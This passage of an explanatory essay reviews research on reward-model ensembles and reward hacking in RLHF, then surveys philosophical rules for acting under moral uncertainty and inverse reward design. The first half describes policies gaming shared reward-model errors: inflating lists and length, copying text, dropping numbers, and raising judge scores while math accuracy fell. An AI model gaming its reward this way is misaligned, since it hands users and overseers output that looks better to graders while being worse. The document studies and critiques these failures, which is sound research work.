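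| Reward | Penalty weight 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Pretraining ensemble | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

All three eventually decline, but the pretraining ensemble declines last and by the least. With the largest reward models, the ensembles' scores on this task were still rising at a weight of 0.01. On summaries at that weight, the largest fine-tuning ensemble did almost as well under the mean rule as the pretraining ensemble (2.36 against 2.37), so varied pretraining isn't always worth its considerable cost.

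Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at what the policies had learned to write. They identified five "hacks" that the members rewarded in common:

- About 8% of the assistant responses in the human preference data were lists, whether annotators had preferred or rejected them. After training on the ensemble, the share was about 50%.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage that a summary copied from the original post also doubled.
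- Rewarding news summaries for consistency made them much shorter.
- The news summaries also left out numbers, which are easy to get wrong.

Training on individual members produced the same tendencies, so averaging them didn't help. The paper's explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses in the training data. But optimization moves the policy far from that boundary, into a region where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way.

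### Why the two papers disagree

The papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found ensembles better than single reward models, and in both, PPO could overoptimize an ensemble if the KL penalty was too weak. But Coste and colleagues described overoptimization as practically eliminated in best-of-K sampling, and this can't be because they searched less, since they used up to 12,500 samples, compared with 64 for Eisenstein and colleagues.

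The training data are a more likely reason. Randomly flipped labels contain no consistent pattern for the members to learn, and each member probably fits the noise differently. The minimum and the variance penalty can use the resulting disagreement. But human preferences contain weak, consistent patterns. In the Reddit data, for example, annotators slightly preferred longer summaries and summaries that copied more. Every member can learn such a pattern, and the policy then exaggerates it. This would also explain why cautious rules helped with noisy labels and made little difference with human data.

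The second reason is how the papers measured quality. In the gold-model design, a shift toward lists counts as a hack only if the gold model scores lists lower. Eisenstein and colleagues had a similar problem, since their main judge was trained on the same data as the ensemble. They repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those data, and this evaluation showed more overoptimization after PPO.

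The two groups also trained differently. Eisenstein and colleagues ran PPO roughly to convergence for each KL penalty. Coste and colleagues tracked scores during runs of 3,000 steps, so a policy might not yet have reached the highest reward available at a given KL divergence.

### An earlier warning about disagreement

Earlier work had already given evidence that reward models fine-tuned from one language model are too alike. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tried to use an ensemble's disagreement to decide which comparisons people should label. They repeatedly drew 16 pairs of summaries at random and asked for a label on the pair the members disagreed about most. After 4,096 labels, the resulting models were no more accurate than ones trained on randomly chosen pairs. The same idea had worked for many simulated robots and Atari games, where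 researchers trained the reward models from scratch.

The method might have failed because all the pairs were about equally informative. To test directly whether disagreement predicts error, Gleave and Irving trained one model on the full data set and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained an ensemble on labels drawn from those predictions, so they could calculate its exact error on each pair. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, where 1 would be a perfect match, so the ensemble's disagreement was a poor guide to where its errors were large. Its average predictions were still well calibrated, meaning that, for example, predictions made with 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time.

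Any rule that penalizes disagreement relies on this signal, and because the correlation is so weak, it will often penalize good responses and overlook bad ones. Gleave and Irving suspected that the shared pretrained model was the cause and suggested pretraining several. Eisenstein and colleagues' pretraining ensembles did better, which supports that suspicion, and the hacks show that new seeds alone don't provide enough variety.

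### Averaging the weights instead of the scores

An ensemble of five reward models scores each response five times. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoid this repeated scoring by fine-tuning several reward models from the same pretrained network and averaging their corresponding weights. The result is a single reward model with parameters that no training run produced.

This is different from averaging scores. Take a tiny network that multiplies its input x by a weight a and then by a weight b, so that its score is abx. One training run ends with a = 3 and b = 1, and another with a = −1 and b = −3. Both networks compute 3x. Averaging their weights gives a = 1 and b = −1, so the merged network computes −x and reverses every ranking on which the two agreed. For any two such networks, the merged score equals the average score minus

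(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂)x/4.

If each weight differs by only 0.1 between the runs, the gap is at most 0.0025x in size, so merging is reasonable for networks whose weights are close. Real networks have many more layers, and WARM relies on an empirical finding that averaging the weights of networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model usually still produces a network that works well.

Ramé and colleagues report that, in their summarization experiments, a policy trained on the merged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained on a single reward model. But merging only works if the members come from the same pretraining run, and such ensembles have the most errors in common, which limits what merging can correct. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested WARM and two other robust reward models on a bias that all three rewarded. With PPO, the bias grew under all of them, and it spread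 to every response soonest under WARM.

In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) look for variety inside a single network. They copy parts of a language model into eight experts, as in the mixtures of experts described earlier. One expert is always active, and a gate selects among the other seven. After training the network on human preferences, they merge the experts into an ordinary reward model, giving the always-active expert a weight of 0.75.

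With reward models of 1.1 billion parameters, PPO training on the better merged versions generally led to higher gold scores than training on WARM or on ensembles of four models. Overoptimization still occurred, but gold scores fell much less after their peak than with an ordinary reward model. In one setting, the gold score of the version with unmerged experts was lower at first but generally kept rising, while the merged version's score peaked and declined. That is a reason to doubt that the merging itself protects against hacking. The reward models were also weak, with accuracies of about 61% or less on three standard preference tests, where guessing gives 50%.

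### Steadier results, the same shared errors

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 test other uses of an ensemble. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) keep the mean score as the reward but multiply the KL penalty for each response by the variance of the members' scores. This lets the policy move further from its starting point where the members agree than where they disagree.

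The experiment used ten reward models, all trained in the same way, to train 80 versions of GPT-2, a small, old language model, with the usual penalty and 80 with the new one. A larger reward model rated the average quality of the policies about the same for both methods (0.31 and 0.34). With the new penalty, however, the variance between policies fell from 0.076 to 0.012, and the share that ended up worse than the starting policy fell from 29% to 5%. For a developer who can do only one training run, the lower risk is valuable even without a better average.

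The paper also reports similar results for language models that act as judges and give a range of scores instead of a single score. With Mistral 7B as the policy and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, the share of bad outcomes fell from 36% to 7%. With an older Gemini model, it fell only from 48% to 41%. In these tests, Banerjee and colleagues defined true quality as the midpoint of the judge's own range. The results show that the method handles noise around the judge's opinion, but not what happens when that opinion is wrong.

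Math problems allow a better test because their answers can be checked. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used the combined judgment of several language models as the reward and measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The panel gave a smoother reward than a single judge. As with a single judge, though, accuracy rose at first and then fell with longer training while the reward kept rising. The policy had apparently found ways of writing that all the judges scored highly. This is one of the clearest failures of an ensemble because accuracy was measured independently of the judges.

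Using judges from different companies may not solve the problem. Afrin and Shihab's audit found that four reward models from three families were worth only about one and a half independent ones, but it measured average overlap. Optimization steers a policy toward the rare cases in which every judge is wrong, and average overlap may not reveal them. Afrin and Shihab cite concurrent work showing that pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the models fail together. For example, suppose three judges are each wrong on 10% of responses and each pair is wrong together on 1%, as they would be if the judges were independent. All three could still be wrong together on anywhere from 0% to 1% of responses, whereas full independence would imply 0.1%. If the figure is 1%, a policy that finds those responses can produce them all the time.

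### Rivals that use one reward model

An ensemble also has to justify its cost. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared one reward model with three smaller ones whose total size was about the same. They combined the three with a variance penalty. The table gives the share of responses that a gold model preferred to a human-written reference, including the results of the paper's own method, SignCert-PO:

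| Task and policy | Before training | One reward model | Three smaller ones | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
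| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

The ensemble did worse than the single reward model on every summarization test. It did better on instructions, but only because training on a single reward model made the policy worse than no training. The ensemble's policy was barely better than the untrained policy in one case and slightly worse in the other. All but the first two of the ensemble's six results in the table come from a single training run each. That is too few to settle small differences, but the gaps on summarization are large. With Pythia 1B, the ensemble still did worse when the reward models were larger.

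SignCert-PO uses one reward model and asks how easily its verdict could change. For each prompt, the policy writes several responses, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The reward model's last layer computes the score as w·h, where h is a list of features of the response and w is a list of weights. If h̄ is the group's average features, a response's score relative to the average is A = w·(h − h̄). Changing w by a vector of length ε changes A by at most ε‖h − h̄‖, so the smallest change that can reverse its sign has length

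Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

The method multiplies each response's influence on training by 1 − ε/Δ, so responses with fragile judgments get little or even negative weight. In effect, it accounts for every reward model whose last layer is close to the trained model's, without training any more models. But these models all use the same features, so they can share errors. Ono and colleagues found that quality collapsed when the KL penalty was very small, so the method still needs one.

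*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) trains one model to predict a distribution of rewards instead of a single score. In its tests, quality began to fall after about 600 steps with ordinary reward models. Ensembles delayed the decline to about 900 steps but hardly improved the best win rate. With the new model, quality held for more than 950 steps and the best win rate improved. *HARVE* (2026) uses examples of successful hacks to estimate which direction in a reward model's features they exploit, then removes that direction, so someone must have found the hack first.

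Another option is to stop optimizing sooner. Suppose quality rises evenly from 0 to 1 with the proxy score, except that the top-scoring 1% of responses are worthless hacks. The highest-scoring of K sampled responses then has an expected quality of K/(K + 1) × 0.99^(K+1), which rises from 0.49 for one sample to 0.81 for ten, then falls to 0.36 for a hundred. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that under certain conditions, including in best-of-K sampling, expected quality has at most one turning point. The paper's algorithm looks for that point using responses with known true quality. This can work even when every available reward model has the same flaw, though it limits the damage without correcting the flaw.

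Ensembles are thus still useful for reducing random errors and the risk of an unlucky training run, but the evidence doesn't support relying on them to prevent reward hacking. The evidence against them is also limited. Most of the recent comparisons come from papers that propose a rival method. Banerjee, Ono, Fu and their colleagues tested policies with at most about 7 billion parameters, so their results don't establish how ensembles would perform with the largest current models.

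### Has a policy exploited the blend itself?

In these experiments, policies exploited errors that the members shared, and probably errors of single members too. Coste and colleagues found that the variance of the members' scores almost tripled during PPO training on the mean with clean labels. With noisy labels it grew by a factor of about 2.5, compared with 20% under a variance penalty. They take this as a sign that the policy was exploiting whichever members overrated its responses. The variance could also have grown because the responses became less familiar to the members. Neither explanation requires an error that exists only in the combination.

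The mean can't overrate a response unless at least one member overrates it by as much or more. The same is true of the minimum and the entropic rule, which never exceed the mean. These rules can still select a compromise that no member ranks first and that turns out to be bad. None of the experiments reports how often this happens. The Mixtral experiment of Cohen and colleagues doesn't settle the matter either, because its imitator was a single network with no separate members to compare.

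Best-of-K sampling would allow a simple test. For each prompt, researchers would record the response the ensemble picks and the one each member would pick. When the ensemble's choice is no member's favorite, they would compare its true quality with that of the favorites, preferably on problems with checkable answers. Such cases may be common, since models from different pretraining runs rarely agreed on the best of 64 summaries. The ensembles' higher win rates suggest that these compromises are usually good when K is 64, so the test should also cover much larger values of K.

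With PPO, the comparison needs several training runs for each member and several for the ensemble, all with the same KL budget. A flaw that is common after training on the ensemble but absent after training on any member alone would be a sign of an exploited blend. One run per member isn't enough, because a hack can be missing from some runs even when the reward models are similar. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, only three of the five members led to as many lists as the ensemble did.

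Merged reward models are the most promising place to look, because a merged model's score can exceed every member's. In the tiny network from before, weights of (1, 3) and (3, 1) both give a score of 3x, while the averaged weights (2, 2) give 4x. Researchers could keep the original members of a WARM model and rescore the trained policy's responses with each of them. Each model's zero point is arbitrary, so they should compare the models' gains over their own scores for a fixed reference response. If the merged model shows a large gain, every member shows little or no gain, and people find the responses no better, the policy has exploited a reward found only in the merged model.

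## Thought experiments: acting on several value systems at once

When an ensemble of reward models selects a response that no member ranks first, people can read the response and judge it. There is no such outside judge for rival views about what is good, so philosophers test rules for acting under moral uncertainty by applying them to imagined choices and checking whether each rule selects the option that seems right.

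### An act that is certain to be second-best

Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the water is rising. A rescuer who thinks the two shafts equally likely has time to close one floodgate. Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, gives these numbers of lives saved, to which the last column adds the average:

| | Men in shaft A | Men in shaft B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close gate 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
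| Close gate 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Close gate 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Parfit calls an act *objectively right* if the agent ought to do it given all the relevant facts, and *subjectively right* if the agent ought to do it given what there is reason to believe. Closing gate 3 is subjectively right but "certain to be objectively wrong", because closing one of the other gates would save everyone. Closing gate 3 remains the best choice until the rescuer is more than 90% sure where the men are. Parfit refers to a similar case in a book by the philosopher Donald Regan.

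In Frank Jackson's 1991 version, a doctor is treating a patient who has one of two equally likely conditions. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) calls the doctor Susan. Drug A cures one condition completely but kills a patient with the other, and drug C does the reverse. Drug B almost completely cures both. Susan should give drug B, although she knows that one of the other drugs would be better. Philosophers call a situation a *Jackson case* if the agent should choose an option she knows is not the best because every other option would be reckless. The robot that peeks through windows to find the otters is in a similar position.

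### From uncertain facts to uncertain values

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord then change what Susan is unsure about. She now has two dying patients, a woman named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte, and one vial of medicine. She knows exactly what the medicine will do. She is certain that she should maximize total welfare, but thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. Their welfare figures give these totals:

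| | Only humans count | Chimpanzees count equally | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both views, but it has the highest average when Susan's credence that chimpanzees count equally is between about 2% and 96%.

The book concludes that "ought" has two senses here. In one sense, Susan certainly ought not to split the drug, since both moral views forbid it, but in the other sense she ought to. The senses must differ, because someone who decides that Susan ought to split the drug doesn't then reject both views for forbidding it.

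Buying moral evidence is another act that can make sense only for an agent who is unsure. Suppose Susan could buy a letter from her future self, written after long reflection on the status of chimpanzees. If she were certain of either view, she would have no reason to buy it, because each view already identifies the right patient. But if she is unsure and the letter is certain to settle the question, it would raise the average from 73.5 to 75, so it would be worth up to 1.5 points.

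The analogy with the miners is incomplete. The rescuer will eventually learn where the men were, while nothing that happens to Anne or Charlotte will show which moral view was correct. The rescuer also counts lives on a single scale, but many moral theories share no common unit. Susan's two views have one because they happen to agree on the value of human welfare.

### What it means to endorse a policy

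Whether any value system endorses a compromise policy depends on what "endorse" means. It can mean that the system ranks the policy first, permits it, or prefers it to doing nothing. In the weakest sense, a system endorses a policy unless there is some alternative that every system prefers.

Suppose two value systems score policy X at (100, 0), Y at (0, 100), Z at (80, 80) and V at (70, 70), where the first number is system 1's score. Doing nothing scores (0, 0). The table shows which systems endorse each policy:

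| Sense of "endorse" | X | Y | Z | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks it first | System 1 | System 2 | Neither | Neither |
| Permits anything within 25 points of the best | System 1 | System 2 | Both | Neither |
| Prefers it to doing nothing | System 1 | System 2 | Both | Both |
| Does not rank it below something the other also prefers | Both | Both | Both | Neither |

A system that permits only the best policy would forbid Z, just as both of Susan's views forbid splitting the drug. So the claim that nobody endorses Z is true in one sense and false in others.

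If p is the credence in system 1, the average scores of X, Y and Z are 100p, 100(1 − p) and 80, so Z has the highest average when p is between 20% and 80%. If the wrong extreme policy is a disaster that scores −1000 instead of 0, X averages 1100p − 1000 and beats Z only when p is above about 98%. An agent therefore needs more confidence to abandon the compromise when the possible disaster is worse.

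Averaging never picks V, because a weighted average preserves unanimous judgments, just as the mean of several reward models' scores does. If wᵢ is the credence in system i, vᵢ(π) is its score for policy π, and every system scores another policy ρ above π, then

Σ wᵢvᵢ(ρ) − Σ wᵢvᵢ(π) = Σ wᵢ[vᵢ(ρ) − vᵢ(π)] > 0,

because every difference in brackets is positive. This holds whatever units the systems use, provided that they all judge the policies using the same beliefs about the facts.

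The converse doesn't hold, because a policy can fall short of the highest average for every p even when no alternative is better on both systems. For example, if a policy scores (40, 40) and the only alternatives are X and Y, neither is better on both systems, but for every p, X or Y has an average of at least 50. A fair coin toss between X and Y has an expected score of (50, 50), which is better on both systems. The policy therefore passes the weakest test of endorsement only if coin tosses don't count as options.

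### Changing the units

Multiplying all of system 1's scores by ten doesn't change how it ranks the policies or gambles among them. But at equal credence, the averages of X, Y and Z become 500, 50 and 440, so X wins instead of Z. Any factor above four makes X win. With the original scores, the compromise Z won at equal credence only because of an assumption about how points on the two systems compare.

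This is a serious difficulty because two reasonable choices of unit can lead to opposite extremes. A variant of a case from Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, involves ten giraffes in one flooding shaft and twenty canaries in another. A rescuer can save all the giraffes, save all the canaries, or leave both shafts open, in which case five giraffes and eleven canaries survive. On one view, all the animals matter equally. On the other, a canary matters a quarter as much as a giraffe. The rescuer finds the two views equally likely:

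| | Equal view | Unequal view | Average if a giraffe is worth 1 on both views | Average if a canary is worth 1 on both views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 | 12.5 | 20 |
| Leave both open | 16 | 7.75 | 11.9 | 23.5 |

The columns for the two views measure value in giraffes. If the common unit is the value of a giraffe, the rescuer should save the canaries, but if it is the value of a canary, the rescuer should save the giraffes. The views are the same in both cases, and neither gives a reason to prefer one unit to the other.

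### One reward function in place of many

An artificial agent that infers what people want faces the same problem with reward functions. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, the learner watches someone act and calculates a posterior over reward functions. It typically assumes that, if r is the person's reward function, the person picks action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(αQ_r(s, a)). Here Q_r is the highest total reward still obtainable after that action, and α measures how reliably the person chooses well. Behavior seldom identifies a single reward function. A driver who always goes around a park may want to protect it or just dislike its narrow roads.

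Recall that an agent can act on the mean of the candidates if it knows how its environment works and will learn nothing more about the reward. Let d_π(s, a) be the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The policy's average value over reward functions rᵢ with posterior weights wᵢ is then

Σᵢ wᵢ Σ d_π(s, a) rᵢ(s, a) = Σ d_π(s, a) [Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ(s, a)].

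The bracket on the right is the mean reward function, so an agent that is unsure about values makes the same choices as an agent that is certain of the mean.

In the example with equal credences, the mean scores for X, Y and Z are 50, 50 and 80. These scores form a complete value system that ranks Z first, but it isn't one of the two candidates. The mean always lies in the candidates' convex hull, so if the candidate set contains all its own averages, for instance because it allows every weighting of safety against speed, the mean is a candidate too. A learner that acts on an average may therefore be acting on values to which it gave no credence, or merely on a candidate it hadn't singled out.

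Both conditions matter. If the environment's dynamics are also uncertain, and the learner's beliefs about the dynamics and the reward are linked, the visits d_π differ between hypotheses and the sum doesn't separate. If the agent can still learn about the reward, the best policy may gather evidence first, as Susan does when she buys the letter. An agent certain of the mean reward would have no reason to do so.

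Acting on the mean can also be reckless in situations the designers never considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a designer's written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants, not as the goal itself. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the key assumption that designers are likely to choose a reward function that leads to good behavior in the *training* environment. Their choice therefore provides little information about anything that environment lacked.

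Suppose a robot meets a type of terrain that was absent from its training. Crossing it saves 2 points of travel time, and the designer's true value for crossing is equally likely to be +5, 0 or −5. The shortcut is then worth 7, 2 or −3. The average is 2, so a robot that maximizes mean reward takes it, while one that maximizes the worst case goes around. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several such cautious planners. Some use the worst case for each state or for a whole trajectory, and others compare each state's reward with that of a reference point. A worst-case rule needs the reward functions to share a common zero, which the reference point provides.

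This kind of caution doesn't prevent unendorsed policies, since the worst-case rule also picks Z. By the minimax theorem, a policy that maximizes the worst-case expected total also maximizes the average for *some* set of weights. The cautious agent therefore still maximizes an average, but it gives more weight to the candidates whose totals could fall the most rather than to the most probable ones.

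### Which rules pick the compromise

Philosophers have proposed several ways to act under moral uncertainty. One is to maximize *expected choiceworthiness*, which means averaging how strongly each theory supports an option, with credences as weights. *My Favourite Theory* instead follows the single theory with the highest credence. Bargaining approaches look for a deal that representatives of the theories would accept. Some philosophers deny that moral uncertainty affects what anyone ought to do. The table applies these positions to X, Y and Z at 60% credence in system 1:

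| | Choice | Choice if system 1's scores are ten times larger | Can it pick a policy that no system ranks first? | Can it follow a plan that every system ranks below another? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | Z | X | Yes | No, if the units stay fixed |
| My Favourite Theory | X | X | Not in a single choice | Yes, over several choices |
| Nash bargaining, from (0, 0) | Z | Z | Yes | Yes, if each choice is a separate bargain |
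| Only the true theory matters | X or Y | X or Y | No | No |

### Expected choiceworthiness and its exchange rates

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend averaging only for theories that measure the size of the differences between options in comparable units. For theories that only rank options, the three use the *Borda rule*, which scores each option by the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it. For X, Y and Z, this discards the information that made Z attractive. Z ranks second on both systems, so all three policies tie at equal credence, and X wins if system 1 is even slightly more probable. The result would be the same if Z scored (1, 1).

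If the theories measure differences but lack a common unit, the book recommends rescaling each theory so that its scores have the same variance. The choice of units then doesn't affect the result, but irrelevant options can. For example, adding a policy that scores (−1000, 10), which both systems rank far below Z, makes System 1's scores vary enormously. Rescaling then shrinks System 1's differences between X, Y and Z, and at equal credence Y wins. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, describe this problem and suggest fixing it by measuring the variance only among options that no other option beats on every theory.

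The deeper objection is that any exchange rate between theories is arbitrary. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, uses the example of total and average utilitarianism. If one unit of total welfare counts as much as one unit of average welfare, then in a world of eight billion people, helping one person matters eight billion times more on the total view, and the average view hardly ever affects a decision. Any other rate needs a justification that neither theory provides.

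Defenders can reply that all theories measure value on one universal scale. Gustafsson answers that there would then be many versions of utilitarianism, differing only in how much everything matters, and that the usual arguments for utilitarianism give no reason to believe one version rather than another.

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness also doesn't automatically favor compromises. In a case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, a donor has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming children is five times as choiceworthy as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% credence in a theory with the opposite ratio. If a dollar for the less favored cause is worth one point, giving $100 to deworming averages 340 points, while splitting it 60–40 between deworming and soup kitchens averages 308, so averaging favors giving all the money to deworming. Averaging favors a policy that isn't the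 best under any theory only if that policy is better than a mixture of the policies that are, as Z is.

Very high stakes create the opposite worry, that one improbable theory will determine the choice. If someone has a one-in-a-million credence in a religion on which saving a soul is worth a billion lives, a donation expected to save one soul has an expected value of 1,000 lives, more than a donation certain to save one child. Critics call this *fanaticism*. Requiring that at least one system rank the chosen policy first would not prevent it, because the improbable theory ranks that policy first.

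### How following one favorite can fail on every theory

My Favourite Theory avoids exchange rates, and each choice it recommends is one that some theory ranks first. Gustafsson defended it with Olle Torpman in 2014, but his 2022 paper gives a strong argument against it. Suppose an agent has equal credence in two theories and is about to read a new argument that will raise its credence in one of them to 60%. Which theory gains also determines the choice that follows:

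| The argument favors | Option | Value on theory 1 | Value on theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | Up | 5 | 1 |
| Theory 1 | Down | 4 | 4 |
| Theory 2 | Up | 1 | 5 |
| Theory 2 | Down | 4 | 4 |

Under My Favourite Theory, the agent goes up in both cases. If theory 1 is true, the argument supports theory 1 with probability 60%, so always going up is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on theory 1. By symmetry, it is also worth 3.4 on theory 2, while always going down is worth 4 on both. An agent that always acts on its favorite theory therefore follows a plan that fails even the weakest test of endorsement. Its path resembles the zigzag of the imitator that picks a new guide at every step.

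The problem also arises when a random event, rather than the argument, determines the stakes. Gustafsson constructs a longer case of this kind, in which My Favourite Theory again leads to a plan that is worse on both theories, scoring 5.3 rather than 6. The Borda rule and variance rescaling fail in the same way when they are applied only to the options currently available.

An agent could avoid the problem by adopting the best plan at the start and sticking to it. Gustafsson objects that this requires ignoring new moral evidence and that no moment deserves such special authority. The first objection seems too strong for this case. The agent that always goes down can accept the argument it reads and still decide that a gain of one point isn't worth risking three.

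But that reasoning compares points across theories, as expected choiceworthiness does. With fixed exchange rates, a plan's total average is the sum of its averages after each possible piece of news, weighted by the probability of that news. Choosing the highest average each time therefore maximizes the total, so the proof for a single choice covers the whole plan. Gustafsson concludes that averaging may still be the best approach even if its exchange rates are arbitrary. He also leaves open the more radical conclusion that being unsure between moral theories is irrational.

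### Bargains between theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explore a way to reach compromises without exchange rates. They treat the theories as parties to a negotiation and apply the solution of the mathematician John Nash, with credences as bargaining power. If uᵢ(a) is option a's score on theory i, pᵢ is the credence in that theory and dᵢ is its score if negotiations fail, the rule picks the option that maximizes

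Π (uᵢ(a) − dᵢ)^pᵢ,

counting only options that leave no theory worse off than dᵢ. Multiplying a theory's scores by ten multiplies this product by the same factor for every option, so the choice doesn't change. With the fallback at (0, 0), the rule picks Z whenever the credence in system 1 is between 20% and 80%. It also leaves both shafts open in the case of the giraffes and canaries, whichever animal fixes the unit.

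At 90% credence in system 1, averaging picks X, while the Nash rule picks X or Z with equal probability, for an expected score of (90, 40). The Nash rule does this because maximizing the product is the same as maximizing Σ pᵢ log(uᵢ(a) − dᵢ), and a logarithm gives more weight to a theory's first gains than to its later ones.

The rule avoids exchange rates but needs a fallback, and imaginary negotiations have no obvious one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider using each theory's worst available score, the result of letting a randomly chosen theory decide, or doing nothing. The choice of fallback can change the result. At 90% credence, letting a randomly chosen theory decide would give (90, 10) on average. With that fallback, the rule picks X with a probability of about 84% instead of 50%.

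Doing nothing is a dangerous fallback because it lets even a theory with tiny credence block almost any option. If X scores −1000 on system 2, the rule can't give X a probability above 7.4%, even if the credence in system 2 is one in a billion. Bargaining is still less prone to fanaticism about huge gains.

Kaczmarek and colleagues take the fallback from a market. Each theory owns a share of the agent's resources proportional to its credence and spends it as it likes unless a deal benefits everyone. The donor who is torn between deworming and soup kitchens therefore divides the money 60–40, since no trade would help both sides. In another case, Jane gives equal credence to a view that favors creating happy people and a view that opposes creating anyone. If f, c and m are the shares of her money that go to a fertility charity, a contraception charity and malaria nets, the two theories score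 her donation at

10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m.

If half the money goes to each theory's favorite charity, the effects cancel and both scores are zero. Giving everything to malaria nets scores 3 on both, so a bargain between the theories would choose it, even though it is wrong under each theory because another option scores higher. Multiplying the second theory's scores by ten wouldn't change the bargain, but averaging the scores would then send all the money to contraception.

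The *moral parliament* represents each theory by delegates who debate and vote. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024) credits the idea to Nick Bostrom and others, and Toby Newberry and Toby Ord developed it further in a 2021 report. Its verdicts depend on the voting rules. If 60% of the delegates represent system 1 and a simple majority decides, X wins without negotiation. If the delegates instead expect a lottery in which each policy's chance equals its share of the votes, voting for their favorites gives an expected score of (60, 40), so all the delegates have a reason to agree on Z.

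Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's most damaging example against bargaining is a person named Jenny, who must make two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can donate to reducing the risk of human extinction or to local homeless people. She is equally torn between two theories with these scores:

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Donate against extinction | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
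| Donate to the homeless | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If the theories bargain over both choices together, starting from each theory's worst score, they agree on (9, 9). Each concedes the choice that affects its score less. If they bargain over each choice separately, the rule recommends tossing a coin for both, and the expected score is (0, 0). Bargaining separately can therefore produce a policy that both theories rank far below an available alternative. Gustafsson's example also shows a loss from separate bargains. If the theories strike a new bargain after the argument appears, again starting from their worst scores, the resulting plan scores 3.64 on both theories instead of 4.

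Bargaining over everything at once would solve this, but no one can list every choice of a lifetime in advance. Averaging avoids the problem if the choices are independent, because it gives the same answer whether they are considered separately or together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively consider bargaining inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, though they don't think the matter is clear-cut. They also doubt that bargaining captures why people like to divide their donations, because it treats dividing the money as no better than a suitably weighted coin toss for the whole sum, and few donors would be just as happy with the coin toss.

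### Does moral uncertainty matter at all?

Elizabeth Harman, Brian Weatherson and Brian Hedden reject the search for such a rule. They argue that what someone ought to do may depend on uncertainty about facts but not about morality. On this view, the rescuer should still close gate 3, but Susan should give the drug to whichever patient the true moral view favors, and would be wrong to split it.

Weatherson objects that hedging between moral theories is a kind of fetishism. The rescuer cares about the miners' lives, and closing gate 3 is the best way to save them. If Susan splits the drug, she seems to care about avoiding wrongness as such, whatever wrongness turns out to be, when a good person should care about the patients.

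MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord answer that a good person can care about both. They also describe an agent who knows only that pressing button A is right according to two theories, while pressing button B is right according to one and wrong according to the other. Pressing A is clearly more reasonable, and the agent's only possible reason for pressing it is a concern for doing right. They motivate the whole subject with a similar case, in which a diner who would enjoy risotto and foie gras equally, and who thinks animal welfare might matter, should order the risotto.

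These examples show that moral uncertainty can bear on a choice, but they are not enough to justify a compromise. Choosing the risotto or button A is permissible on every theory the agent takes seriously, whereas splitting the drug is forbidden by both theories in that case. A critic could therefore accept that one should avoid needless moral risk and still deny that one should ever do what is certainly wrong. The argument for splitting depends mainly on how reckless the alternatives seem, and on whether readers find that recklessness as clear as in the case of the miners.

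The critics' position also has a drawback, because an agent can't follow it without knowing which value system is true. An agent that did follow it would never choose a policy that the true system ranks below another. But anyone who designs an agent to act on uncertain values still needs a rule for choosing without that knowledge.

### Simulated agents with divided credence

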